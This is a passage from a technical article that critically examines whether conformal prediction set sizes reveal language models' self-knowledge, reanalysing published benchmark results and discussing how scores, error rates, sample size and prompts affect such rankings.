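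In every subject, accuracy was also lower on questions with larger sets, and in most subjects sets with a single answer were right close to 90% of the time. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest holding back answers that come with large sets, for example by sending them to a human reviewer. Their figures also show that set size depends little on how well confidence is calibrated. Marketing had the smallest sets but the largest average calibration error (7 percentage points), while high school biology had the smallest error (1 point) and sets averaging 3.2 options.

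### Five tasks and six options

Ye and colleagues used set size to compare models. They tested open-weight models from 2023 and early 2024, and their main ranking covers eleven with roughly 6 to 14 billion parameters. They prepared 10,000 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks.

| Task | Dataset | Where the four possible answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | MMLU | Four original options |
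| Reading comprehension | CosmosQA | Four original options |
| Commonsense inference (how does this event continue?) | HellaSwag | Four original options |
| Choosing a reply in a dialogue | HaluDial | Two original options and two from other questions |
| Choosing a summary of a news article | HaluSum | Two original options and two from other questions |

Every question also has two options that are never correct, "I don't know" and "None of the above". Ye and colleagues added them to make the tasks harder.

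For each task, the benchmark uses half the questions to set the threshold and the other half to test it, with the error rate set to 0.1. If a set is empty, the procedure adds the model's most likely option. The reported set size is an average over two scores, LAC and APS, and three prompt wordings, so that no single score or wording decides the result.

The next table gives the averages over the five tasks. LAC coverage is between 89.9% and 90.7% for every model, so only APS coverage has its own column.

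| Model | Accuracy | Reported size | LAC size | APS size | APS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 2.17 | 1.64 | 2.70 | 95.2% |
| Yi-6B | 69.0% | 2.36 | 1.98 | 2.74 | 94.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.7% | 2.38 | 2.07 | 2.68 | 94.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 2.43 | 2.14 | 2.71 | 93.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.4% | 2.56 | 2.31 | 2.82 | 92.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 59.9% | 2.63 | 2.21 | 3.04 | 94.0% |
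| InternLM-7B | 49.3% | 3.41 | 3.22 | 3.61 | 91.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5% | 3.09 | 3.03 | 3.14 | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 45.9% | 3.13 | 3.03 | 3.23 | 91.1% |
| MPT-7B | 27.2% | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 90.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.74 | 90.2% |

### The three headline findings

Ye and colleagues first report that a more accurate model can have larger prediction sets than a less accurate one. In their four examples, the model with larger sets is 10 to 19 percentage points more accurate. On dialogue, for instance, InternLM-7B answers 43.7% of questions correctly and MPT-7B 24.4%, but InternLM's sets average 3.63 options and MPT's 3.59.

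In the benchmark, a larger model can also have larger prediction sets than a smaller one from the same family. Qwen-72B is more accurate than Qwen-14B on reading comprehension and dialogue, but its sets average 1.90 options against 1.74 on reading comprehension and 2.09 against 1.94 on dialogue. On exam questions, Qwen-7B's sets average 3.26 options, while those of the much smaller Qwen-1.8B average 3.20.

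Third, instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, tends to enlarge the sets. The Llama-2 chat models had larger sets than the base models at all three model sizes. With prompts in chat format, they were also less accurate. With the base model's plain prompts, the 7B and 13B chat models were more accurate than their base versions but still had larger sets. The Yi chat models were less accurate and had larger sets, and the Falcon chat models had larger sets even where their accuracy improved. Results for DeepSeek were mixed.

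Ye and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should report set size alongside accuracy, because popular leaderboards show only accuracy, which counts only the top answer. They prefer set size to entropy or perplexity, which measure how spread out a model's probabilities are. Entropy stays the same if the probabilities of right and wrong options are swapped, but set size depends on a conformal threshold calculated from the right answers' scores. In a test on InternLM-7B, set size stayed fairly stable at temperatures from 0.2 to 10, while sets based on perplexity changed greatly.

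However, a random score would also reach coverage of about 90%, so this coverage does not support their conclusion that the sets are meaningful and that set size is therefore a reliable indicator of uncertainty.

### Combining accuracy and set size

An earlier version of the paper merged accuracy and set size into a single number, uncertainty-aware accuracy or UAcc:

UAcc = (accuracy ÷ average set size) × √K,

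where K is the number of options. With six options, UAcc equals accuracy when the average set has √6 ≈ 2.45 options. It is higher than accuracy for smaller sets and lower for larger ones.

UAcc can widen, narrow or reverse the gap between two models. On exam questions, Qwen-14B's accuracy is 11.6% higher than Yi-6B's in relative terms, but its UAcc is 28% higher. On commonsense inference, InternLM-7B's lead over DeepSeek-7B shrinks from 8.3% in accuracy to 1% in UAcc. On summarisation, Mistral-7B is slightly more accurate than Llama-2-13B but has a lower UAcc. When scores are averaged over all tasks, however, the rankings by accuracy and UAcc differ only in the order of Qwen-7B and Llama-2-13B.

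This is unsurprising, because accuracy raises UAcc twice, directly and by making the sets smaller. For the invented models A, B and C from the previous section, with four options and α = 0.1, UAcc is 1.80, 0.78 and 0.47. Model A scores more than twice as high as B, although only B can tell which answers it knows.

The later paper *Beyond the Score* (2025), which tests language models as essay graders, defines UAcc differently, as accuracy times √(K / average set size). Doubling the average set size reduces this version by 29%, compared with 50% for the original. For a model with 60% accuracy, six options and an average set size of three, the original formula gives 0.49 and the later one gives 0.85, so scores from the two formulas can't be compared.

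### How far the ranking departs from accuracy

*Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, repeats the first headline finding and adds that accuracy and certainty are inversely correlated in some cases. But across the whole benchmark, the more accurate models are almost always more certain. The rank correlation between accuracy and small average sets, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.97 for the eleven models, where 1 means identical orders. Only two of the 55 pairs of models are out of order, and both involve InternLM-7B. Within single tasks, the correlation ranges from 0.81 for summarisation to 0.95 for commonsense inference.

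The average ranking therefore adds little to a ranking by accuracy. Any evidence about self-knowledge has to come from individual tasks where the two rankings differ, starting with the four cases that Ye and colleagues point out. The next table lists the more accurate model of each pair first. Its last column gives the set sizes Ye and colleagues obtained after removing the two options that are never correct, again averaged over LAC and APS.

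| Task and models | Accuracy | Reported size | LAC size | Size without never-right options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: InternLM-7B, MPT-7B | 43.7%, 24.4% | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.54, 3.62 | 3.13, 3.75 |
| Exam questions: Qwen-7B, Llama-2-7B | 55.2%, 45.6% | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.82, 3.05 | 2.78, 3.45 |
| Commonsense: Qwen-14B, Yi-6B | 91.0%, 76.5% | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.01, 1.53 | 1.54, 1.77 |
| Summarisation: InternLM-7B, Falcon-7B | 34.4%, 24.7% | 4.47, 3.92 | 4.43, 3.93 | 3.69, 3.77 |

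Three of the four reversals disappear with LAC alone, and all four disappear without the never-right options.

The dialogue reversal was tiny, with InternLM's sets only 0.04 options larger than MPT-7B's. MPT-7B and Falcon-7B are right about as often as they would be by guessing among the four answers, and guessing gives an average set size of 3.6 at 90% coverage, so their sets show almost no knowledge of the questions. Ye and colleagues report no error bars, but when they tested four large models on summarisation with three prompt wordings, the wording alone changed the LAC set sizes by 0.06 to 0.15 options.

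On the dialogue task, InternLM's LAC sets average 3.54 options. A model with the same 43.7% accuracy would need sets of about 3.5 if it were equally confident on every question and couldn't rank the three options it didn't choose. InternLM's set sizes here therefore give no sign that its confidence tracks its errors.

### Why APS penalises confident models

On exam questions and commonsense inference, the reversals come from APS. Its coverage rises with accuracy, reaching 99.2% for Qwen-14B on commonsense inference. With 5,000 calibration and 5,000 test questions, chance would typically move coverage only about 0.6 percentage points from its 90% target.

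The likely cause is the rule for empty sets. APS leaves a set empty when the top option's probability is above the threshold, as with the near-certain question earlier. An empty set always misses the right answer, so the procedure uses up its allowed errors on the questions the model is most certain about, and has to keep many options on the other questions to reach 90% coverage. The benchmark then adds the top option to each empty set. These options are nearly all right, so coverage rises far above 90%, but the other sets stay the same size.

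A model with flat probabilities has few empty sets of this kind, which would explain why APS coverage for MPT-7B and Falcon-7B stays at 90%. Averaging LAC with APS thus compares confident models at a higher coverage than unconfident ones. On commonsense inference, Qwen-14B's set size is 1.01 options with LAC and 3.03 with APS, while Yi-6B's is 1.53 and 2.22. Yi-6B's reported average of the two is therefore smaller, although its LAC sets are about half an option larger than Qwen-14B's.

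### The cost of "I don't know"

The summarisation reversal still appears with LAC, but it disappears when the two options that are never right are removed. InternLM-7B's sets average 4.47 options on this task, more than the four that could be right. Without the two extra options, the average falls to 3.69, slightly below Falcon-7B's. The original comparison therefore depended on how well each model ruled out those two options.

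Ye and colleagues conclude that the extra options make little difference, because the average set sizes stay similar and models rarely choose either one. This conclusion is reasonable for the overall ranking but not for close comparisons. Yi-6B chooses "I don't know" on 5.9% of exam questions, more often than any other model, and removing the two options cuts its average set size on the exam questions from 3.20 to 2.41. Mistral-7B's average falls only from 2.80 to 2.48, so Yi-6B's sets go from larger than Mistral-7B's to smaller, on average.

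Counting "I don't know" as a wrong answer is also odd in a benchmark of uncertainty. A model that puts probability on this option mainly when its best guess would be wrong is showing self-knowledge. Yet the benchmark treats the option as one more member of a larger prediction set.

Removing the never-right options also removes most of the evidence that larger models have larger sets. The published set sizes allow 40 comparisons between models of neighbouring size in the same family (eight pairs of models on five tasks). The larger model has larger sets in five of these comparisons, but without the never-right options this holds in only one of those five, Qwen-72B against Qwen-14B on reading comprehension (1.52 against 1.41). Qwen-14B answers 91.5% of the questions on that task correctly, so at an allowed error rate of 0.1 it can have small sets without any self-knowledge.

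When a chat model is more accurate than its base version and still has larger sets, the difference in accuracy can't explain the larger sets. But these results also average LAC with APS and include the options that are never right. Instruction tuning could have made the models worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it could have changed how sharp their probabilities are or how much probability they give to "I don't know".

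### Comparisons that could reveal self-knowledge

The fairest comparison is between models of similar accuracy that both make more errors than α allows. The best such pair in the published tables is Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B on commonsense inference. Qwen-7B answers 63.7% of the questions correctly and Mistral-7B 62.9%, but their LAC sets average 2.02 and 2.36 options, both at almost exactly 90% coverage. For models with equal confidence on every question, that difference in accuracy would account for only about 0.02 options of the gap. The gap remains without the options that are never right (2.15 against 2.48).

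Qwen-7B's probabilities are therefore more informative about the answers than Mistral-7B's. Qwen-7B may be better at detecting its own errors, or just at ruling out implausible continuations. The published averages don't show which explanation is right, but the rank comparison or the AUROC from the previous section could.

Comparing models with similar accuracy doesn't always make their set sizes comparable. On reading comprehension, Llama-2-7B answers 65.8% of questions correctly and has a reported average set size of 2.39, while DeepSeek-7B answers 65.4% correctly and has a reported average of 2.77. Leaving out the answer options that are never correct shrinks the difference in set size from 0.38 to 0.06.

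The most striking reversal in the data, which Ye and colleagues don't single out, is between Qwen-7B and Llama-2-7B on summarisation. Qwen-7B is right on only 32.5% of questions, ninth among the eleven models, but its sets are the fifth smallest with either score. Llama-2-7B is right on 45.6%, but its sets are larger with LAC (3.45 against 2.93), with APS (3.15 against 2.91) and without the never-right options (2.93 against 2.84).

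Even this reversal may have little to do with self-knowledge. Two of the four possible summaries come from other questions and usually describe a different article. A model that rules out those two but often picks the wrong summary of the right article will have low accuracy and fairly small sets. Such a model would resemble the invented Model D, which had small sets but no self-knowledge.

Ye and colleagues found that the order of the three Llama-2 models stayed the same at every error rate from 0.05 to 0.3, and that using only 10% of the data for calibration instead of 50% made little difference. However, these models' average accuracies are far apart (46.5%, 60.4% and 72.2%), so their order was unlikely to change. Rankings are less stable when models are closer. With a separate threshold for each task, Yi-34B has smaller sets than Qwen-72B (1.93 against 2.06), but with one threshold for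 all five tasks it has larger ones (2.18 against 2.10).

### Accuracy at each set size

Comparing one model's accuracy across set sizes gives much more direct evidence. InternLM-7B's top answer was right about 87% of the time when its prediction set contained a single answer, and about 13% of the time when the set contained all six options.

InternLM's overall accuracy can't explain this difference, because the same model answered both groups of questions. If its set sizes had nothing to do with its errors, its top answers would be equally accurate at every set size. Its option probabilities therefore contain information about which answers are wrong. The comparison between models would have suggested that InternLM was especially poor at recognising uncertainty, because its sets are unusually large for its accuracy.

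The figure for six-option sets is lower than the 25% expected from guessing among the possible answers. This may be partly because InternLM sometimes chooses one of the options that are never correct. It does this on about 4% of summarisation questions, the task on which its sets are largest.

Accuracy by set size is a limited measure of self-knowledge because it doesn't show how many questions get each set size. A model could have the same 87% and 13% accuracy at the two extremes while giving nearly every question a set of four. The differences in accuracy may also reflect how hard the questions are for any model. Kumar and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing accuracy within each subject, although questions in one subject still vary in difficulty.

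### Models without logits and questions without options

The first version of the benchmark left out models available only through an interface that doesn't provide logits. A later version includes OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by estimating their option probabilities from 50 samples. These estimates are therefore multiples of 2%, and an option with a true probability of 1% has about a 60% chance of not appearing at all.

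Options that never appear in the model's samples are a problem for conformal prediction, because LAC and APS both give them the worst possible score, 1. If, on more than 10% of the calibration questions, the right answer never appears in the samples, the threshold at α = 0.1 is also 1, and every set contains every option unless the procedure breaks ties at random. A model that almost always repeats the same answer could then get very large sets just because 50 samples were too few to rank its other options.

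Ye and colleagues also tried TriviaQA, where models write their own answers. Coverage fell to between 77% and 89%, which makes the set sizes hard to compare.

Free-text sets may reveal little even when coverage is adequate. *TECP* (2025) samples ten answers per question and scores each by the uncertainty of its tokens. On TriviaQA and CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, the average set held close to nine answers at α = 0.1 and about one at α = 0.9, with only small differences between models. A random score would produce similar sizes, because it would keep nine answers in ten at α = 0.1 and one in ten at α = 0.9. The paper interprets the similarity between models as a sign that conformal prediction works for any model, but we would also expect it if the score carried little information for any of them.

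Sampling makes it possible to test models that reason before answering. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a benchmark of clinical questions, uses repeated samples to compare DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, with two other models of the same size. It reports coverage and set size by medical specialty, along with the accuracy of the most frequent answer, so readers can see when small sets accompany high accuracy.

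### Later benchmarks of the same kind

More recent benchmarks have used Ye and colleagues' method with different models and questions. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) applied it to about 2,000 medical exam questions. They tested open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models because those models' token probabilities aren't available.

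Most models again had larger sets where they were less accurate. Machcha and colleagues also changed the questions by adding an option to abstain and by removing the detail that mattered most for the answer. Adding the option enlarged the sets much more than removing the detail did. Human annotators thought abstaining was appropriate on 78% of a sample of 49 questions with a missing detail, so one might expect a model with good self-knowledge to become much less certain. But the typical model's accuracy hardly changed without the detail, which suggests the models could often still find the expected answer.

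The effect of the abstain option is hard to interpret for the same reason as the effect of "I don't know" in the earlier benchmark. The option is never the right answer to a complete question, so including it makes a set larger without making the set more likely to contain the right answer. This may explain why adding the option raised both GPT-4.1's accuracy and its average LAC set size in one prompting condition, an exception that Machcha and colleagues found puzzling.

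*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods of retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. Most used the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers turned open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions by having Google's Gemini write wrong answers designed to be hard to rule out. Across methods, average accuracy and average set size had a correlation of −0.76, so more accurate methods generally had smaller sets.

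The main exception was REPLUG, which has the model read each retrieved document separately and then adds up the resulting probabilities. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, REPLUG and another method, RAPTOR, were both right 67% of the time, with coverage of 90% and 91% respectively. REPLUG's sets averaged 3.72 options, while RAPTOR's averaged 2.32. This comparison avoids most of the problems of ranking different models, because the language model, the questions and the accuracy are the same. The large difference in set size comes from how each method retrieves and combines documents, not from the language model.

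## How choices of measurement change a ranking by set size

The size of a system's prediction sets depends on the language model, the nonconformity score, the error rate, the sample of questions and the prompt. Changing any of the last four can reverse the order of two unchanged models.

### The choice of score

In *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024) used random forests on ten datasets and built prediction sets with three scores at α = 0.1. The scores were LAC, APS and a 0–1 score, which gives 0 to the classifier's top answer and 1 to every other answer. The table shows the average set sizes for three of the datasets.

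| Dataset (number of categories) | LAC | APS | 0–1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition (26) | 0.97 | 2.49 | 1.00 |
| Satellite images (6) | 1.02 | 1.32 | 4.79 |
| Income (2) | 1.11 | 1.23 | 2.00 |

Letter recognition has the smallest sets of the three with LAC and the largest with APS. The ranking changes because the gap in set size between LAC and APS varies across the three, from about 0.1 to 1.5 categories.

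A ranking by set size therefore ranks pairs of a model and a score. Averaging LAC and APS sizes, as Ye and colleagues do, doesn't stop the ranking from depending on the score, because the average is another measure with its own ranking. Researchers also disagree about what the two sizes mean. Machcha and colleagues take LAC size to measure uncertainty and APS size to measure how well the model ranks the right answer, although both sizes depend on the order of options across questions as well as within them.

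Another choice is where the probabilities come from. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, compared probabilities read from the logits with the frequencies of 20 sampled answers. For six small open-weight models, they measured how well the entropy of each separated right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, the average AUROC was 0.661 with logits and 0.673 with samples; on a set of medical questions, it was 0.618 with logits and 0.626 with samples. Such close agreement is to be expected, because the answers were one token long and the sampling temperature was 1, which made the frequencies rough estimates of the same probabilities.

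The choice of measurement may matter more when models write longer answers. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, review 106 studies of conformal prediction for language models. They expected methods that use only a model's outputs to give larger sets than methods that use its logits, but found the opposite, especially for open-ended questions. They suggest that poorly calibrated token probabilities cause this. For LAC, though, poor calibration enlarges the sets only if it also changes the order of options across questions.

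The comparison is also indirect because, as Ashby and colleagues warn, the studies differ in their data splits, temperatures and calibration set sizes. One method in the review, SConU, had the second-smallest sets of nine methods on MMLU, even though its coverage was about 99.5%, well above the 90% target. But SConU first filters out questions on which the model is unusually uncertain, so its sets are probably small partly because the remaining questions are easier.

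### Error rates and very accurate models

When a model's accuracy exceeds 1 − α, the procedure leaves some sets empty, and the average size can fall below one. This happened with LAC on six of the ten datasets that Dhillon and colleagues tested. At 90% coverage, the average can't fall below 0.90 options, which is what a perfect answer key would give.

This leaves almost no room for differences in self-knowledge. Suppose two models each answer 95% of four-option questions correctly. The first is equally confident on every question and can't rank the options it didn't choose. The second knows 93.3% of the answers for certain and guesses on the rest. With unlimited calibration data, their average LAC set sizes are as follows.

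| Error rate α | Equally confident on everything | Knows which answers it knows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 2.80 | 1.12 | 1.68 |
| 0.01 | 3.40 | 1.16 | 2.24 |

At α = 0.10, a model that knows exactly which of its answers are wrong averages only 0.05 fewer options per set than a model without that knowledge. If the benchmark fills empty sets with the top answer, the difference disappears and both models average exactly 1. At α = 0.01, the same knowledge reduces the average by more than two options.

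Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues report a case of this saturation. They calibrated an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories, and tested whether larger sets could reveal that an image came from a different or altered dataset. At α = 0.10, with empty sets filled, set size had an AUROC of exactly 50%, which is chance, in all four comparisons they highlight. Set size was evidently the same for every image. At most one option can reach a probability cut-off above 0.5, so with such a cut-off every filled set contains one answer. At α = 0.01, the AUROC rose to between 57% and 95%.

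Older question sets now pose this problem for language models. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asked models each question repeatedly and checked whether the most frequent answer was acceptable. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it was acceptable on an estimated 94.6% of grade-school mathematics questions and 96.8% of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Today's leading models are stronger than GPT-4.1, so set sizes at α = 0.1 can reveal very little about them on questions this easy. Researchers have been slow to run into the problem because they mostly test weaker models. Only 19% of the models in the studies that Ashby and colleagues reviewed were closed-source, and none came from Anthropic.

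Mouzouni avoids a fixed α by finding the highest confidence level at which the most frequent answer alone is enough. This "reliability level" is the number of calibration questions for which that answer is acceptable, divided by n + 1. It still distinguishes between very accurate models, but, as Mouzouni explains, it estimates the accuracy of the most frequent answer. It therefore doesn't show whether a model can tell which of its answers are wrong.

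A smaller α restores the differences in set size but requires more calibration questions and a more accurate answer key. At α = 0.01, the procedure needs at least 99 calibration questions to exclude any answers. With 1,000 questions, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, so a handful of wrong answers in the key can determine it. The other remedy is to use harder questions, which lower accuracy, so a more practical error rate such as 0.1 can again be below the share of questions that the models get wrong. But the answer key still has to be reliable, which may be difficult to ensure for hard questions.

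Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, proposes setting α according to the model's accuracy, A, instead. One option is to measure set size at α = (1 − A)/2. Another is to average set size over all values of α from 0 to 1 − A, since users would rarely want to allow more errors than the model already makes. Boman uses this average to compare non-conformity scores, but says that setting α by accuracy only partly solves the problem of comparing results across models.

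Boman's average works surprisingly well on the invented models from earlier. Models A and C, with accuracies of 90% and 70%, each had the same confidence on every question. Both average 2.5 options, as would any such model with four options per question, whatever its accuracy. Model B, whose confidence tracked which of its answers were right, averages 1.6. The measure therefore ranks B ahead of A, whereas a fixed α of 0.1 does not.

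Even with α tied to accuracy, average set size depends on more than self-knowledge. Model D has no self-knowledge, but it beats B with an average of 1.5 because the right answer is always among its first two choices. A version of B that knows only 20% of the answers averages 2.2, although it is just as good at telling which ones it knows. Tying α to accuracy also means that the models no longer have equal coverage, so a user can't use the result to find out which model gives smaller sets at a required error rate.

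Some systems choose α for other reasons. CP-Router, described by Ashby and colleagues, sends a question to a more expensive reasoning model when a cheaper model's prediction set is large. It picks the α that gives varied set sizes and a good balance between single answers and larger sets. This suits a system that divides questions into two groups, but set sizes from two models tuned this way would not be comparable.

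### How much of a gap is chance

Set size also varies by chance because the threshold comes from a limited sample of calibration questions. The 0–1 score is an extreme case, where every set contains one answer if the classifier's top answer is correct on enough of the calibration examples, and every possible answer otherwise. On the satellite images, Dhillon and colleagues report an average size of 4.79 with a standard deviation of 2.14, as would be expected if about three quarters of the calibration sets led to six categories and the rest to one. A researcher with only one calibration set would therefore have reported an average size of either 1 or 6.

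LAC and APS usually change more gradually, but the problem is the same. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, point out that the usual measures of efficiency are averages over many possible calibration sets, while users normally have only one. They define set stability as

Var(E[set size | calibration data]).

The inner average is over new questions, so the variance measures how much the average set size would change with a different calibration set. This variance falls with more calibration data. It is higher for methods that adapt the threshold to each input, because they rely mainly on the few calibration examples similar to that input.

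Dhillon and colleagues derive the expected set size for any number of calibration questions. An option with score r stays in the set if the threshold is at least r. The threshold is the k-th lowest of the n calibration scores, so this happens when at most k − 1 of them are below r. If F(r) is the chance that a right answer scores below r, the number below r follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability F(r). Therefore,

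expected set size = Σ_y E[P(Binomial(n, F(s(X, y))) ≤ k − 1)],

where the sum runs over the candidate answers y and the average E is over questions X.

A researcher can estimate F from one labelled dataset and then calculate the expected size for any α and n. In the experiments, these estimates were close to the average sizes from 1,000 repetitions with different data splits. For APS on letter recognition, the estimate and the average were both 2.49, and the method's range for the expected size was 2.26 to 2.77. Dhillon and colleagues caution that for LAC and APS these ranges may not be valid confidence intervals, although they worked well in practice.

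The sample size needed to detect a gap of 0.05 options depends on how much average set size varies from sample to sample. With 5,000 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.42 percentage points. Model C's sets grow by 0.10 options for each added point of coverage, so calibration alone gives its average set size a standard deviation of about 0.042. Model B's sets grow by only 0.04 options per point, which gives 0.017. Noise from a test set of 5,000 questions raises the totals to about 0.044 for Model C and 0.023 for Model B.

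The difference between two models like C, tested on separate samples, then has a standard error of about 0.06, so a gap of 0.05 could easily arise by chance. The researcher would need about 31,000 calibration questions and as many test questions for that gap to be twice its standard error. For two models like B, about 8,600 of each would be enough.

Testing both models on the same questions usually reduces these numbers, because a sample that happens to be hard tends to enlarge both models' sets. The error bar should therefore be on the difference between the models. One way to calculate it is to resample the calibration questions and the test questions separately many times, recalibrate both models each time, and record the difference in set size. Averaging over many random splits of one question set, as Kumar and colleagues did, removes the effect of chance in how the questions were split,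 but not in which questions the benchmark included.

### Finer measures than set size

For a single question, set size is a coarse measure of uncertainty. Chau and colleagues note that at a fixed error rate, set size can take at most K + 1 values, from 0 to K, where K is the number of options. With four options, a benchmark's questions fall into at most five groups, and those in the same group count as equally uncertain.

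Chau and colleagues recover the lost detail from the p-values of the options. An option's p-value is

p(y) = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x, y)) / (n + 1),

and the prediction set contains the options with p-values above α. They examine several ways to summarise a question's p-values, including two older ones:

- fuzziness = the sum of all the p-values minus the largest
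- unconfidence = the second-largest p-value

If an empty prediction set counts as having one option, fuzziness is the average number of options beyond the first, across all error rates from 0 to 1. Unconfidence is the share of those error rates at which the set contains more than one option.

The next table shows both for the near-certain, split and flat questions, calculated with the nine calibration scores from the first example. It also includes a "leaning" question with option probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04.

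| Question | p-values | Set size at α = 0.2 | Set size at α = 0.1 | Fuzziness | Unconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Leaning | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Split | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Flat | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Set size doesn't distinguish the near-certain question from the leaning one at α = 0.2, or the leaning question from the split one at α = 0.1. Fuzziness puts all four questions in a sensible order. Unconfidence ranks the split question as the most uncertain because it depends only on the strongest competitor to the top answer.

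Chau and colleagues tested these measures on selective prediction with image classifiers. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 90%. The table gives results with the LAC score. "Average log size" is the average of the logarithm of the set size over all error rates, so each further option adds less to it.

| Measure of uncertainty | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
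|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set size at α = 0.01 | 84.5% | 96.0% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| Set size at α = 0.05 | 86.1% | 94.6% | 84.1% | 86.5% |
| Set size at α = 0.10 | 86.1% | 91.4% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Fuzziness | 86.4% | 97.6% | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| Unconfidence | 86.3% | 97.7% | 83.5% | 86.2% |
| Average log size | 87.3% | 97.8% | 85.1% | 88.1% |
| One minus the top probability | 87.3% | 96.7% | 85.3% | 86.9% |

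On all four datasets, average log size did better than set size at all three error rates, and it beat the best of the three by 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The error rate at which set size did best differed between datasets. On Caltech-101, set size did worst at α = 0.10, as one would expect for a very accurate classifier. Fuzziness was less dependable than average log size. On ImageNetV2 it did worse than set size at all three error rates, probably because it gives too much weight to unlikely categories when there are so many.

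These results are weaker evidence for using conformal prediction to measure self-knowledge. The classifier's top probability, which needs no calibration set, did about as well as average log size on CIFAR-100 and slightly better on Tiny ImageNet. When the p-values were computed with APS or two related scores, the top probability did better than all five summaries of them in every test of selective prediction. Someone who only wants to know whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones can test the confidence directly.

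### Prompts, options and settings

Rewording a prompt can change a model's option probabilities and therefore the size of its prediction sets, by up to 0.15 options for Ye and colleagues' large models. Kumar and colleagues handled this by averaging the probabilities over prompts, which measures the performance of a single system that uses all the prompts. Ye and colleagues averaged the set sizes instead, which measures how a typical prompt performs.

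Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, argue that averaging discards useful information. An option may score well on average because it scores well consistently or because one wording raised its score. Their score therefore checks how consistently an option ranks near the top across rewordings or slightly different versions of a model. On image and language tasks, it kept coverage on target and made the sets smaller when the variation was informative. When the scores hardly varied, it behaved like ordinary conformal prediction. A model tested with this score could therefore rank above one tested with a single prompt without having more self-knowledge.

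The number of options changes what a given set size means. At 90% coverage, a system that ignores the question includes an average of 3.6 options when there are four and 9 when there are ten. Correia and colleagues' bound implies that, with sets of two, the input removes at least about 0.5 bits of uncertainty when there are four equally likely options and about 1.7 bits when there are ten. Dividing set size by the number of options only partly corrects for this, because a test can add absurd options that any model will rule out, which lowers the ratio even though the models have shown no further knowledge. Options that are never right can also enlarge the sets, as "I don't know" did for some models in Ye and colleagues' benchmark.

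Temperature and numerical precision are also measurement choices. Doula and Mühlhäuser recommend reporting them as prominently as the model and the dataset. If a provider may change these settings after calibration, one safeguard is to calibrate separately for each possible combination and use the highest threshold. Coverage then meets the target under every combination, but the sets are larger than most combinations require. With this safeguard, one model could have larger sets than another because it is more sensitive to its settings, even if both would have equally small sets without the safeguard under the settings users actually get.

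### What a ranking should report

For readers to interpret a ranking by set size, it should report at least the following:

- **Score:** the formula, whether the probabilities come from logits or samples (and how many samples), and the treatment of ties and empty sets.
- **Results for each model:** accuracy, coverage and average set size, with at least one error rate below the share of questions that the most accurate model gets wrong.
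- **Sample:** the number of calibration and test questions, and an error bar on the difference between any two models whose order matters.
- **Questions:** the number of options, how many of them can ever be right, the prompt wordings, and how the results from different wordings were combined.
- **Settings:** the exact model version, temperature and numerical precision, for both calibration and testing.
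- **Evidence of self-knowledge:** the number of questions with each set size and the accuracy of the top answer at each size, or the AUROC of the model's confidence in its top answers.

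## Abstention rates and the number of claims kept

A prediction set needs a list of candidate answers, which free text doesn't provide. Conformal methods for free text instead start from the answer the model wrote, and either delete its doubtful claims or withhold the whole answer. As with prediction sets, the guarantee holds however poor the scores are, so any evidence of self-knowledge has to come from how many claims the system deletes or how many answers it withholds.

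### Deleting doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, a method that ensures that, with probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in an answer is true.

1. Have the model answer n calibration questions, and use a language model to split each answer into short claims.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. Higher is better here, unlike with a nonconformity score.
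3. Mark each claim as true or false.
4. For each answer, find the lowest threshold above which every claim is true. This is the score of the false claim with the highest confidence, or zero if the answer has no false claims.
5. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
6. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above this threshold, and merge them into readable text.

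The proof applies the earlier rank argument to these lowest safe thresholds. If the new answer's lowest safe threshold is no higher than the chosen one, every remaining claim is true.

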